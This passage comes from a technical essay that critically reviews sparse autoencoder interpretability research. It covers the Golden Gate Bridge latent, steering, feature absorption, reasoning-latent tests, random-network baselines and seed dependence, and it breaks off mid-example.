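The graded activations came from the autoencoder's own training text, so they included any ordinary text that activated the latent. They are therefore decent evidence of the share of activating passages that are about the bridge, which is one of the two rates needed to support a label. The researchers had more trouble measuring the other rate, the share of bridge passages that activate the latent, because it is hard to generate text about a subject without bias. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents on each sentence.

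The bridge latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Many latents respond to images of any kind, so the researchers excluded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge latent was the most active. A latent that responded only to the English words "Golden Gate" would not have responded to the photograph or the Greek sentence, so these results rule out some narrow labels. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence is an easy case and weak evidence about how often the latent would miss a passing mention of "the bridge" in a letter from San Francisco.

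The same paper tests a different label more rigorously. One latent was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, so it might have represented Python bugs or typing errors. The researchers found that it was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but inactive on typing errors in English prose. Each test could have refuted one of the candidate labels. They chose the label "errors in code", but added that they had not shown the latent to cover all such errors.

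"The Golden Gate Bridge feature" also implies that there is only one. The five most active latents on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were the Golden Gate Bridge latent, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks. How finely an autoencoder divides a subject also depends on the autoencoder's size. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

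### Concepts with no latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. To find a latent for each borough, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then described what activated each one, and a person judged whether any description identified the borough. Even in the largest autoencoder, only about 60% of the boroughs had a matching latent.

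Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. Often mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. The researchers estimated from the pattern across four categories of words that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion live latents.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" concludes that the model contains many more features than the paper identifies, perhaps by orders of magnitude. But it also notes that several latents can jointly specify something that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A missing latent therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, and it is only modest evidence that a larger autoencoder would have a latent for it.

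### Forcing the latent to ten times its maximum

To steer the model, the researchers split each activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error. At every token, they set the bridge latent to a fixed value in the reconstruction, added the error back, and let the later layers continue from the result. When they fixed the latent at ten times its highest value on the training text, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

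Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. When someone asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and its love stories were about a car that longed to cross. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, said that researchers had found "millions of concepts" in the "mind" of Claude and called the intervention a "precise, surgical change".

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives a more cautious account. It reports that interesting results typically required values outside the range that ordinary text produces, and that different latents needed different values. It suggests that this may be because only one latent was changed at a time, when it would normally be active together with several related ones. At 100 times the maximum of the ordinary range, the model typically broke down and repeated a single token, so ten times the maximum is somewhere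 between normal operation and nonsense.

Templeton and colleagues regarded steering as compelling evidence that their labels matched how the model uses its features, but they warned that a latent could in principle "consistently respond to something, and then have no function". They distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying" when discussing latents labelled with deception and power-seeking. They added that a latent for dangerous AI might be active simply because the model is explaining that it has been trained to be harmless, and that it "remains unclear" how the model uses such latents.

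Their best evidence about whether the model uses a latent came from ablating latents other than the Golden Gate Bridge one. They gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active latent to zero in turn. The five latents whose removal most lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" were labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. Setting a latent to zero is a much gentler change than setting it to ten times its maximum, since nearly all latents are at zero on any given token. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

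Ablation also showed that a latent's activity is a poor guide to its importance. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on that prompt. Across this prompt and one about a sad character, the correlation between a latent's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering the same model with 29 latents related to social bias and politics, rather than reporting single examples. The model's scores on a general knowledge test held up fairly well with steering factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. Some effects matched the latents' labels. For instance, turning up a latent for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-abortion answers more often. But the same latent also shifted answers about immigration by about 22 percentage points, while an immigration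 latent shifted them by only about 4. Anthropic concluded that there is a "disconnect" between the contexts that activate a latent and the behaviour that steering with it produces.

### The coffee latent and the coffin

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt could not inspect Claude, so they tried to reproduce the results on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model whose weights are public. They used existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

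The basic result held up for a latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee text in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely the text related to coffee. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered and with coffee at a steering coefficient of 2.

Other latents fit their labels less well. In layer 29, a latent labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". Steering against it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A latent labelled with Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". A third, labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

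Ronge and colleagues treat the coffin case as undermining the claim that latents correspond to human concepts. The case does refute the label "coffee". But the activating text and the steering effect both point to the letters "coff", which suggests that a single thing lies behind both results and was mislabeled. It is more awkward for Anthropic's method that nobody could have discovered this from the label.

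Labels were also a poor way to tell similar latents apart. Layer 18 had five latents whose labels mentioned coffee or cafés. For each one, the researchers chose ten words that should fit its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for the café latent. In the normalised scores they report, the matching latent was the most active on only two of the five word lists. The latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison".

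Steering was fragile as well:

- With a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1, "My favorite sport is" changed from baseball to soccer. Tennis appeared only at 2.
- A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5. At 6 and 8 it produced "a simple cup of hot tea" before it got to coffee, and at 8 the grammar began to fail.
- A latent for pigeons never produced a pigeon when the researchers asked for an example of a bird. At 2, 5 and 10 it produced the American robin.

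These cases show that failures are easy to find, which matters to anyone relying on steering for safety. They don't show how common failures are, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Some of the odd results may also be noise. The model sampled its words partly at random, and the researchers fixed the random seed, so a slight change in the probabilities could have turned baseball into soccer without any connection to tennis. Ronge and colleagues' coefficients aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they multiplied the latent's direction by a chosen number, whereas Templeton and colleagues used multiples of each latent's highest observed value.

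### Sparse autoencoders as factor analysis

In *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), the literary scholars Leif Weatherby and Tyler Shoemaker and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht make a broader objection, using the bridge latent as their main example of "automated reification". They describe a sparse autoencoder as a modern, computationally intensive form of factor analysis, the technique the psychologist Charles Spearman used to derive *g*, the supposed general factor behind intelligence test scores.

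In the simplest kind of factor analysis, a person's score on test j is

score = λⱼ g + a part specific to test j

where the loading λⱼ says how much *g* contributes to that test. If scores and *g* each have a variance of 1 and the specific parts are unrelated to anything else, the correlation between tests j and k is λⱼ × λₖ. Suppose that three tests correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce all three figures exactly, and it is tempting to conclude that a single ability produces the scores.

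But the same correlations could arise without any such ability. Suppose that people have thousands of small, unrelated skills, and that the three tests draw on random selections of 64%, 49% and 36% of them. Any two tests then have some skills in common, and their expected correlation is the square root of the product of their percentages. For the first two tests this is √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, and for the other pairs it is 0.48 and 0.42. A psychologist could still calculate *g* for everybody in this example, although nobody has such an ability.

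Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht take their history from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould argued that Spearman and his successor Cyril Burt extracted a number from correlations, decided that it was a thing in people's heads, and then used it to explain the correlations. Gould also observed that any set of variables can be factored, and Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. They object that Anthropic's researchers left the interpretation of features to Claude, whereas psychologists at least had to interpret their factors themselves. They also object that the bridge feature is a cherry-picked success among labels that often match their texts badly.

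The comparison with factor analysis is fair as far as training goes. An autoencoder's low loss doesn't show that the model contains parts matching its features, just as a good fit to a table of correlations doesn't show that people contain parts matching the factors. Good label scores don't show this either, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with components frozen at random values score about as well as fully trained ones.

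The charge of cherry-picking is partly right. Templeton and colleagues said they chose the bridge latent and three others for their straightforward interpretations. But they also compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. The essay does not discuss that comparison.

When a model labels its own latents, it reads passages of text as a person would, without access to its own activations. This makes the process less circular than it sounds. In Ronge and colleagues' study, one company's model labelled latents from another company's model, and the labels still went wrong. The errors more likely come from requiring a single short description than from having a model label its own latents.

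### What steering adds to the comparison

Templeton and colleagues set the bridge latent to about ten times its highest recorded value and observed how the model's output changed. Spearman could not do the same to somebody's *g* and observe the effect on test scores. Weatherby and his co-authors describe the experiment without considering that factor analysis has no equivalent, which is the biggest difference between the two cases. The label came from text that activated the latent, while steering used the latent's decoder column, which is a separate vector. Of all possible subjects, steering shifted the output to the one on the label, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the later layers did nothing with that direction.

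Steering doesn't show whether the latent is a single working part of the model, though. In the example with thousands of small skills, a teacher who improved all of them at once would raise all three test scores. Increasing a real *g* would also raise them, so researchers couldn't tell from the scores which account was right. Adding a vector to an activation likewise changes many numbers at once. The later layers might respond to the whole combination, or several parts of the model might each respond to a different piece of it. To find out, researchers would have to change the pieces separately.

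The size of the change is another difficulty. Suppose that the latent never exceeds 6 on ordinary text, and that a later neuron that promotes the word "bridge" responds only when the latent's contribution exceeds 20. Forcing the latent to 60 would fill the output with the word "bridge", even though the neuron never responds to the latent on ordinary text. Claude 3 Sonnet may contain no such neuron, but steering at ten times the maximum can't rule one out. Setting the latent to zero on text about the bridge would be a better test.

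A latent's effect may also differ between contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents in Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few latents changed the scores in one consistent way. Latents connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than latents connected with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, but even the fact-related latents usually had effects that varied in several independent ways. A latent can therefore affect the output without having one consistent effect on it.

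### If a feature explains understanding, what explains the feature?

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against what he called the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, and each direction stands for something a person can understand. A large enough catalogue of features would then describe the model completely. Smith worked on sparse autoencoders himself and accepted the much weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions. He doubted that many researchers would defend the strong version if somebody spelled it out, but thought that plans to list every feature and check each for safety depended on it.

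One of his objections is that learning more latents is not necessarily better. Suppose that a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with more latents than it needs could learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and miss the simpler description that uses six. In the extreme case, it could have a latent for every piece of training data.

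A system can also have information without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may rank one move above another because it searched thousands of continuations, with no internal variable for the reason. If we conclude that a London borough has a feature still to be found because Sonnet can name the borough, we assume that every piece of information a model has gets its own direction.

Smith also raised a regress problem, and he gave it more weight in a later review of his essay. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. Adding a second feature inside the first would only postpone the question. In the review, Smith wrote that the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which every feature has a meaning humans can understand. He added that he should have said outright that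 the strong feature hypothesis is wrong, though he still considered autoencoders useful for exploration.

"The model recognises the bridge because it has a bridge feature" has much the same form as "opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue." Both give a name in place of an explanation. But the bridge latent is more informative than the dormitive virtue, because researchers can identify its vector and layer, and can add the vector to the model. They are like a chemist who has isolated a fraction of opium and found that it makes animals drowsy, and who knows where to look next but not how the drug works.

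The regress stops if the parts do simpler jobs than the whole. An account of the bridge latent might start with earlier units that respond to the word "Golden", to the Greek name or to suspension cables in a photograph, then show how their outputs combine to activate the latent and what later layers do with the result. None of those units would need to understand what the Golden Gate Bridge is. Smith's objection therefore rules out treating the latent as the place where understanding happens, but the latent can still be one step in a longer explanation. Photographs and text in foreign languages activate the same latent in the middle layer, so earlier layers must do a great deal of processing that has yet to be explained.

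### Which claims hold for the bridge latent

The activation claims are secure, since anyone with the model and the autoencoder could repeat the calculation.

The label claim is false as it stands, because the latent is also weakly active on other landmarks. With a higher threshold, it is close to true that the latent is active only on references to the bridge. The claim that it is active on all references to the bridge has much less support, and a higher threshold can only make that claim harder to satisfy.

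The model probably uses this direction in the modest sense that its later layers respond to it by making text about the bridge more likely. The match between the text that activates the latent and the steered output is good evidence for this. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the direction at ordinary activation values, and it doesn't show that this latent is the model's main representation of the bridge, let alone its only one.

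The state claim would be that the steered model believes it is the Golden Gate Bridge. It does write that it is the bridge, but its other answers fit that belief badly. One proposes spending $10 on driving across the bridge, which a bridge could not do. The answers make more sense if steering made the model more likely to write about the bridge, and it therefore described itself as the bridge when asked about itself.

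## A latent for words beginning with S that misses some of them

People can disagree about whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so someone defending that label for a latent can blame a stray activation on the label's vagueness. There is much less room for disagreement about a word's first letter, and a program can sort a model's whole vocabulary by it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to check latents against their labels.

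### Finding the first-letter latents

The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts that state the first letters of a few words and stop before the last word's letter. After "dog has the first letter:", the model should continue with D, and it is good at this task. They recorded the residual-stream activation at the token for "dog" and trained a linear probe for each letter, holding out a fifth of the words for testing. Then they took autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for the model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly from the rest.

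The two rates needed to support a label have standard names. For the S latent, precision is the share of words activating it that begin with S, and recall is the share of words beginning with S that activate it. A common summary of the two is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is high only when both rates are high.

No autoencoder's latents matched the probes on F1. When an autoencoder had few latents active on an average token, its first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall. When it had many active, they tended to have low precision and high recall. The number of active latents that gave the best F1 also differed from letter to letter.

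One autoencoder for layer 3 had an average of 59 active latents. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words beginning with S and has an F1 of 0.81. The F1 alone isn't enough to tell whether the latent mainly misses words beginning with S or mainly activates on other words, because a precision of 0.95 with a recall of 0.71 gives the same F1 as a precision of 0.71 with a recall of 0.95.

### What happens on the word "short"

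Latent 6510 is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 is active instead, and it responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

Chanin and colleagues found that latent 1085 also carries information about the first letter. Its decoder column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe (the dot product of the two directions after scaling both to length 1), about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 on "short", so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

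To test whether this affected the model's answers, they scored them by the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for a token) minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 (setting it to zero) lowered the score by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction and ablated only what was left, the effect disappeared.

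They call this feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's function and the general latent doesn't activate in those cases. The ablations are good evidence for a use claim about the S direction, because the model relied on it even for "short". They also show that the label claim about latent 6510 is false, since the latent doesn't activate on "short" even though the model still represents the word's first letter.

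A further experiment set the correct letter's latent to zero and another letter's latent to its usual value, in order to change the model's answer. With the best autoencoders this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, since setting a latent to zero does nothing if it is already off.

To count cases of absorption, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as a case if one other latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest ablation effect. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, and was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases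 where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent stays weakly active. It also can't cover layers after the 17th, by which point Gemma-2-2B has copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

The results in *AbsTopK* (2025) correspond to absorption scores of 0.24 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.25 for a JumpReLU one at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 3 of the much smaller Pythia-70M, the scores were 0.53 and 0.50, respectively.

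### Why training produces the gap

Absorption lowers the autoencoder's loss whenever one property implies another. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for "is the word *short*", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Since "short" begins with S, t never occurs without s. The probabilities below come from Chanin and colleagues' toy model and are far higher than they would be for real words.

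| Token | Activation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "short" | s + t | 0.05 |
| any other word beginning with S | s | 0.20 |
| anything else | 0 | 0.75 |

The natural solution has one latent with s as both its encoder row and its decoder column, and a second with t as both. On "short", both latents equal 1 and the reconstruction is s + t.

In the absorbing solution, the first latent has the encoder row s − t and the decoder column s. The second has the encoder row t and the decoder column s + t. On "short", their values are

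(s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0

t · (s + t) = 1

so the second latent rebuilds s + t by itself. On any other S word, the first latent has the value 1, the second has the value 0, and the reconstruction is s. Both solutions therefore rebuild every activation exactly, but their average total latent activity differs:

without absorption: 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30

with absorption: 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25

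There are also solutions in between. If the first latent's encoder row is s − δt and the second's decoder column is t + δs, the reconstruction is still exact and the loss is 0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20. Each small increase in δ lowers the loss, so gradual training favors moving all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

Absorption still lowers the penalty when every decoder column has length 1, as in the comparison in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Length matters because s + t is longer than 1, and a longer column lets its latent have a smaller value. With every column at length 1, the second latent needs a value of √2, or about 1.41, on "short". The penalty is then 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20 = 0.27, which is less than 0.30. Absorption also helps a TopK autoencoder, which doesn't penalise activity but allows only a fixed number of active latents. "Short" then uses one of them instead of two, which leaves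 room for a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere.

The algebra shows that absorption gives a lower loss, but not that training will produce it. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained a small autoencoder on artificial activations built from four known directions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one (the specific property) occurred only with another (the general property), the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. In a variant where the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent's value fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both properties were present.

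Each property had its own direction in these artificial activations, so a latent with unexplained exceptions isn't evidence that the language model itself lacks a separate direction for the property.

### How absorption differs from splitting

Feature splitting also replaces a general latent with more specific ones, which are easier to label. In an autoencoder for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens beginning with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a probe on a letter's best latent, then adding others one at a time. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. A researcher who finds both the lower-case and capital latents can combine them into a good detector for the letter.

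Splitting still has a drawback. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that if a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the autoencoder no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, though the language model might well use that general feature.

Absorption leaves the general latent in place, but with exceptions that its label doesn't reveal. Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on a small model that had itself been trained on children's stories. The autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the autoencoder with 1,000, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent.

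*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for almost the reverse case, in which an autoencoder represents apples, bananas and pears with a shared fruit direction and no separate latents. An autoencoder may therefore score well on one kind of absorption and badly on the other.

### Attempts to repair it

The best-known fix is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues arranged the latents in a fixed order and divided them into groups. The first group has to rebuild the activation alone, the first two groups have to rebuild it together, and so on. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions.

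Suppose the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the second. With full absorption, the first group has no active latents on "short", so it outputs zero, with a squared error of 2. Without absorption, it outputs s, with an error of 1. Absorption now adds 1 to the error on each "short" but, with columns of length 1, reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59 × α. Full absorption would therefore give a lower total loss than no absorption only if α were above about 1.7.

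On artificial data, the Matryoshka version recovered general directions that an ordinary autoencoder had absorbed. However, it rebuilds activations somewhat less accurately. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, gives Matryoshka the best absorption scores at typical sparsity levels, but finds that TopK rebuilds activations better with the same number of active latents. Above 200 active latents per token, Matryoshka was often no better than the other autoencoders.

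Jin and colleagues instead added a penalty that discourages latents with similar decoder columns from representing the same information. On Gemma-2-2B, this reduced absorption without worsening reconstruction, although Matryoshka autoencoders still had less absorption. Their mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse. They warn that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are fairly similar.

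*Tree SAE* (2026) reports results close to Matryoshka's with another hierarchical design. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting the patterns of words that occur together in the training text also reduced absorption in two models. Absorption now looks like a problem that researchers can reduce, with some trade-offs, but have not solved.

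Chanin and colleagues' measure of absorption depends on labelled examples, which are easy to get for first letters. A repair that works for spelling may also work for a latent labelled "deception", but whether it does is much harder to check.

### Latents for reasoning that respond to phrasing

Absorption mainly lowers recall. Labels for more abstract subjects can also have low precision. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* when they tested latents that seemed to detect reasoning.

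They chose candidates as earlier researchers had, by comparing activations on written-out reasoning with activations on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). But written-out reasoning also has its own vocabulary, such as "Wait" and "First, I need to", so a latent that only detected "Wait" could separate the two kinds of text well.

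Sparsity may favour such latents. Suppose a cue word contributes 1.0 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with a typical size of 0.1 in each. A sparsity penalty that reduces every value by 0.25, stopping at zero, leaves the cue at 0.75 but keeps less than 2% of the squared size of the rest, by a formula that Ma and colleagues prove. This mechanism differs from absorption because it doesn't require one property to imply another.

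The first test inserted a few of a latent's most activating words or phrases into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of candidate latents became significantly more active, though some of these increases were small. In the 14 combinations with counts published in the main text, 74% of candidates became significantly more active, and 44% rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which counts as a large effect.

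For 248 of the candidates that did not respond, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked for counterexamples of two kinds:

- Text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half its maximum on the reasoning texts. One latent was strongly active on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately."
- Paraphrases of reasoning that left the latent almost inactive. Another latent was active on a subtraction problem about stickers when the text said "the operation I need to perform", but not when the same subtraction appeared in impersonal sentences.

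None of the 248 latents passed. This is strong evidence against labelling them "reasoning" without qualification, but the test was strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions to each one. Few latents of any kind would pass it; latent 6510, for example, would fail on "short".

What counts as reasoning is also less clear than which words begin with S. In one of the supposedly non-reasoning texts, a narrator assembling a bookshelf says "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". Many people would call that reasoning. The paraphrases are better evidence because they keep the steps of the argument and change only the wording.

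Ma and colleagues conclude only that the usual selection method doesn't establish that a single latent tracks reasoning. The model could still represent reasoning across many latents, or in a latent that responds to a mixture of cues and content. Even if a latent detected reasoning in text perfectly, that wouldn't show that the model itself was reasoning when the latent was active.

### Which property the label names

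Applying Peirce's step to latent 6510 gives a property that a token has if and only if the latent is active on it. "Short" begins with S but lacks this property, so the label "begins with S" names a different property, however natural it sounds. Something like "begins with S and isn't the word *short*" would be closer, but probably still needs more exceptions.

Latent 6510 misses "short" because another latent learned to represent the S in that word, so repeating the measurement won't help. If its errors were random, it would be reasonable to call it an imperfect S detector, just as we say that a slightly inaccurate thermometer measures temperature. That description also assumes that there is something for the latent to detect. The probe and the ablations support this assumption for first letters, but the candidates for "reasoning" have no comparable support.

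The label "S latent" may describe what the latent adds to a reconstruction (its decoder column) better than it describes when the latent is active. In the absorbing solution above, the decoder column is still exactly s, so steering with it would add only the S direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder columns yet never be active on the same input, or have columns at right angles yet always be active together in fixed proportion.

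Reading a latent's strongest activations can't reveal this kind of error. If the 20 most activating tokens all begin with S, that is some evidence of high precision, at least for strong activations. It isn't evidence about recall, because *short* doesn't activate the latent and so can't be among the examples, even if weaker activations are included. "Begins with S" and "begins with S, except for *short*" fit all of these examples equally well, and anyone asked for a brief label would choose the first.

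Scoring the label on passages where the latent is inactive can show that the latent misses some words, but only if the sample includes one of them. The reliable way to measure recall is to start with a list of words beginning with S and check which ones leave the latent inactive. To do the same for a latent labelled "deception", researchers would need deceptive passages varied enough to include the exceptions, and would have to choose them without knowing what the exceptions are.

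## Latents found in untrained networks and latents that change with the random seed

Most latents lack the independent evidence that Chanin and colleagues had for first letters, so a researcher who writes about "the model's X feature" assumes that the trained model has this feature and that it is a single feature. Researchers have tested the first assumption by training autoencoders on untrained networks, and the second by training several autoencoders on the same network and comparing the results.

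### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A network's weights start out as random numbers. If an autoencoder finds latents in the untrained network that are as convincing as those it finds after training, then finding convincing latents isn't evidence that the network learned anything they represent.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

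- the ordinary trained model
- the model before its first training step
- a model in which random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector every time a token occurs, so that the word "small" never looks the same twice.

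A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score each label, a language model used only the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that had activated the latent. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. The gap in label scores was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Label scores therefore seem to become less useful for detecting training in larger models, which are the ones people most want to interpret.

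In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to the word "papers". In a fully randomised version, another responded about equally to "Christian leaders" and to the name Hans Christian Andersen. These latents track tokens, which helps to explain the scores, because a label can describe a token accurately even if the network hasn't learned what the token means.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that separated trained networks from randomised ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity across different tokens. This is zero if one token accounts for all the activity, and ln 4, about 1.39, if four tokens share it equally. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as latents came to respond to a wider range of tokens. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy isn't enough on its own, because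 the control's latents had it too, and their labels explained nothing. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and had labels that fit.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the good scores on random networks. One is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words, and that a random network preserves this. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a list with few non-zero entries, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

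Wx = (WD)z.

The vectors are now the columns of WD instead of D, but the same few entries of z are non-zero, so an autoencoder can still find the vectors. The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. When the researchers put structureless random vectors through a small untrained network, the outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely as those from structured inputs. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more.

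A label claim can therefore be true of a network that has learned nothing. The later layers of a random network respond to the "papers" direction, as they do to most directions, but they do nothing with it that relates to papers, so a use claim would be false. Heap and colleagues don't deny that autoencoders find more than this in trained models, but they argue that an average label score can't show it.

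### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the opposite experiment, in which the language model was trained but part of the autoencoder was random. In one version, the decoder columns stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder rows stayed fixed while the decoder and thresholds learned. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder columns could move only while their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

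The headline scores are close to those of full training: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a subject without changing others. But with the decoder or the encoder completely fixed, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and editing scores also fell to about 0.6. The soft-frozen version explained 0.79 of the variance and edited facts as well as the fully trained one.

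In the soft-frozen version, training can still turn columns substantially toward particular targets. A column that starts at a random direction r can move to 0.8r + 0.6t, where t is any direction perpendicular to r. Its cosine similarity with t is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The good results of this version are therefore weak evidence that learning the directions is unnecessary.

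The single-latent probing result is more damaging, because in one comparison the completely frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training. With 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so finding one that separates positive from negative film reviews is weak evidence that the model has a unit for sentiment.

The same paper tests recovery directly, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Each of the four autoencoder designs tested had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Evidently, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its latents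 don't match true directions. The paper presents this as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general.

### Matching latents from two runs

The random seed determines an autoencoder's initial parameters. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

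Latent 12 in one run has no reason to correspond to latent 12 in the other, so the researchers first had to pair them up. Suppose that each run has just four latents. The decoder columns in run A are the four axes, from A1 = (1, 0, 0, 0) to A4 = (0, 0, 0, 1). In run B they are

B1 = (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0)

B2 = ⅓ (0, 2, 2, −1)

B3 = ⅓ (0, −1, 2, 2)

B4 = ⅓ (0, 2, −1, 2)

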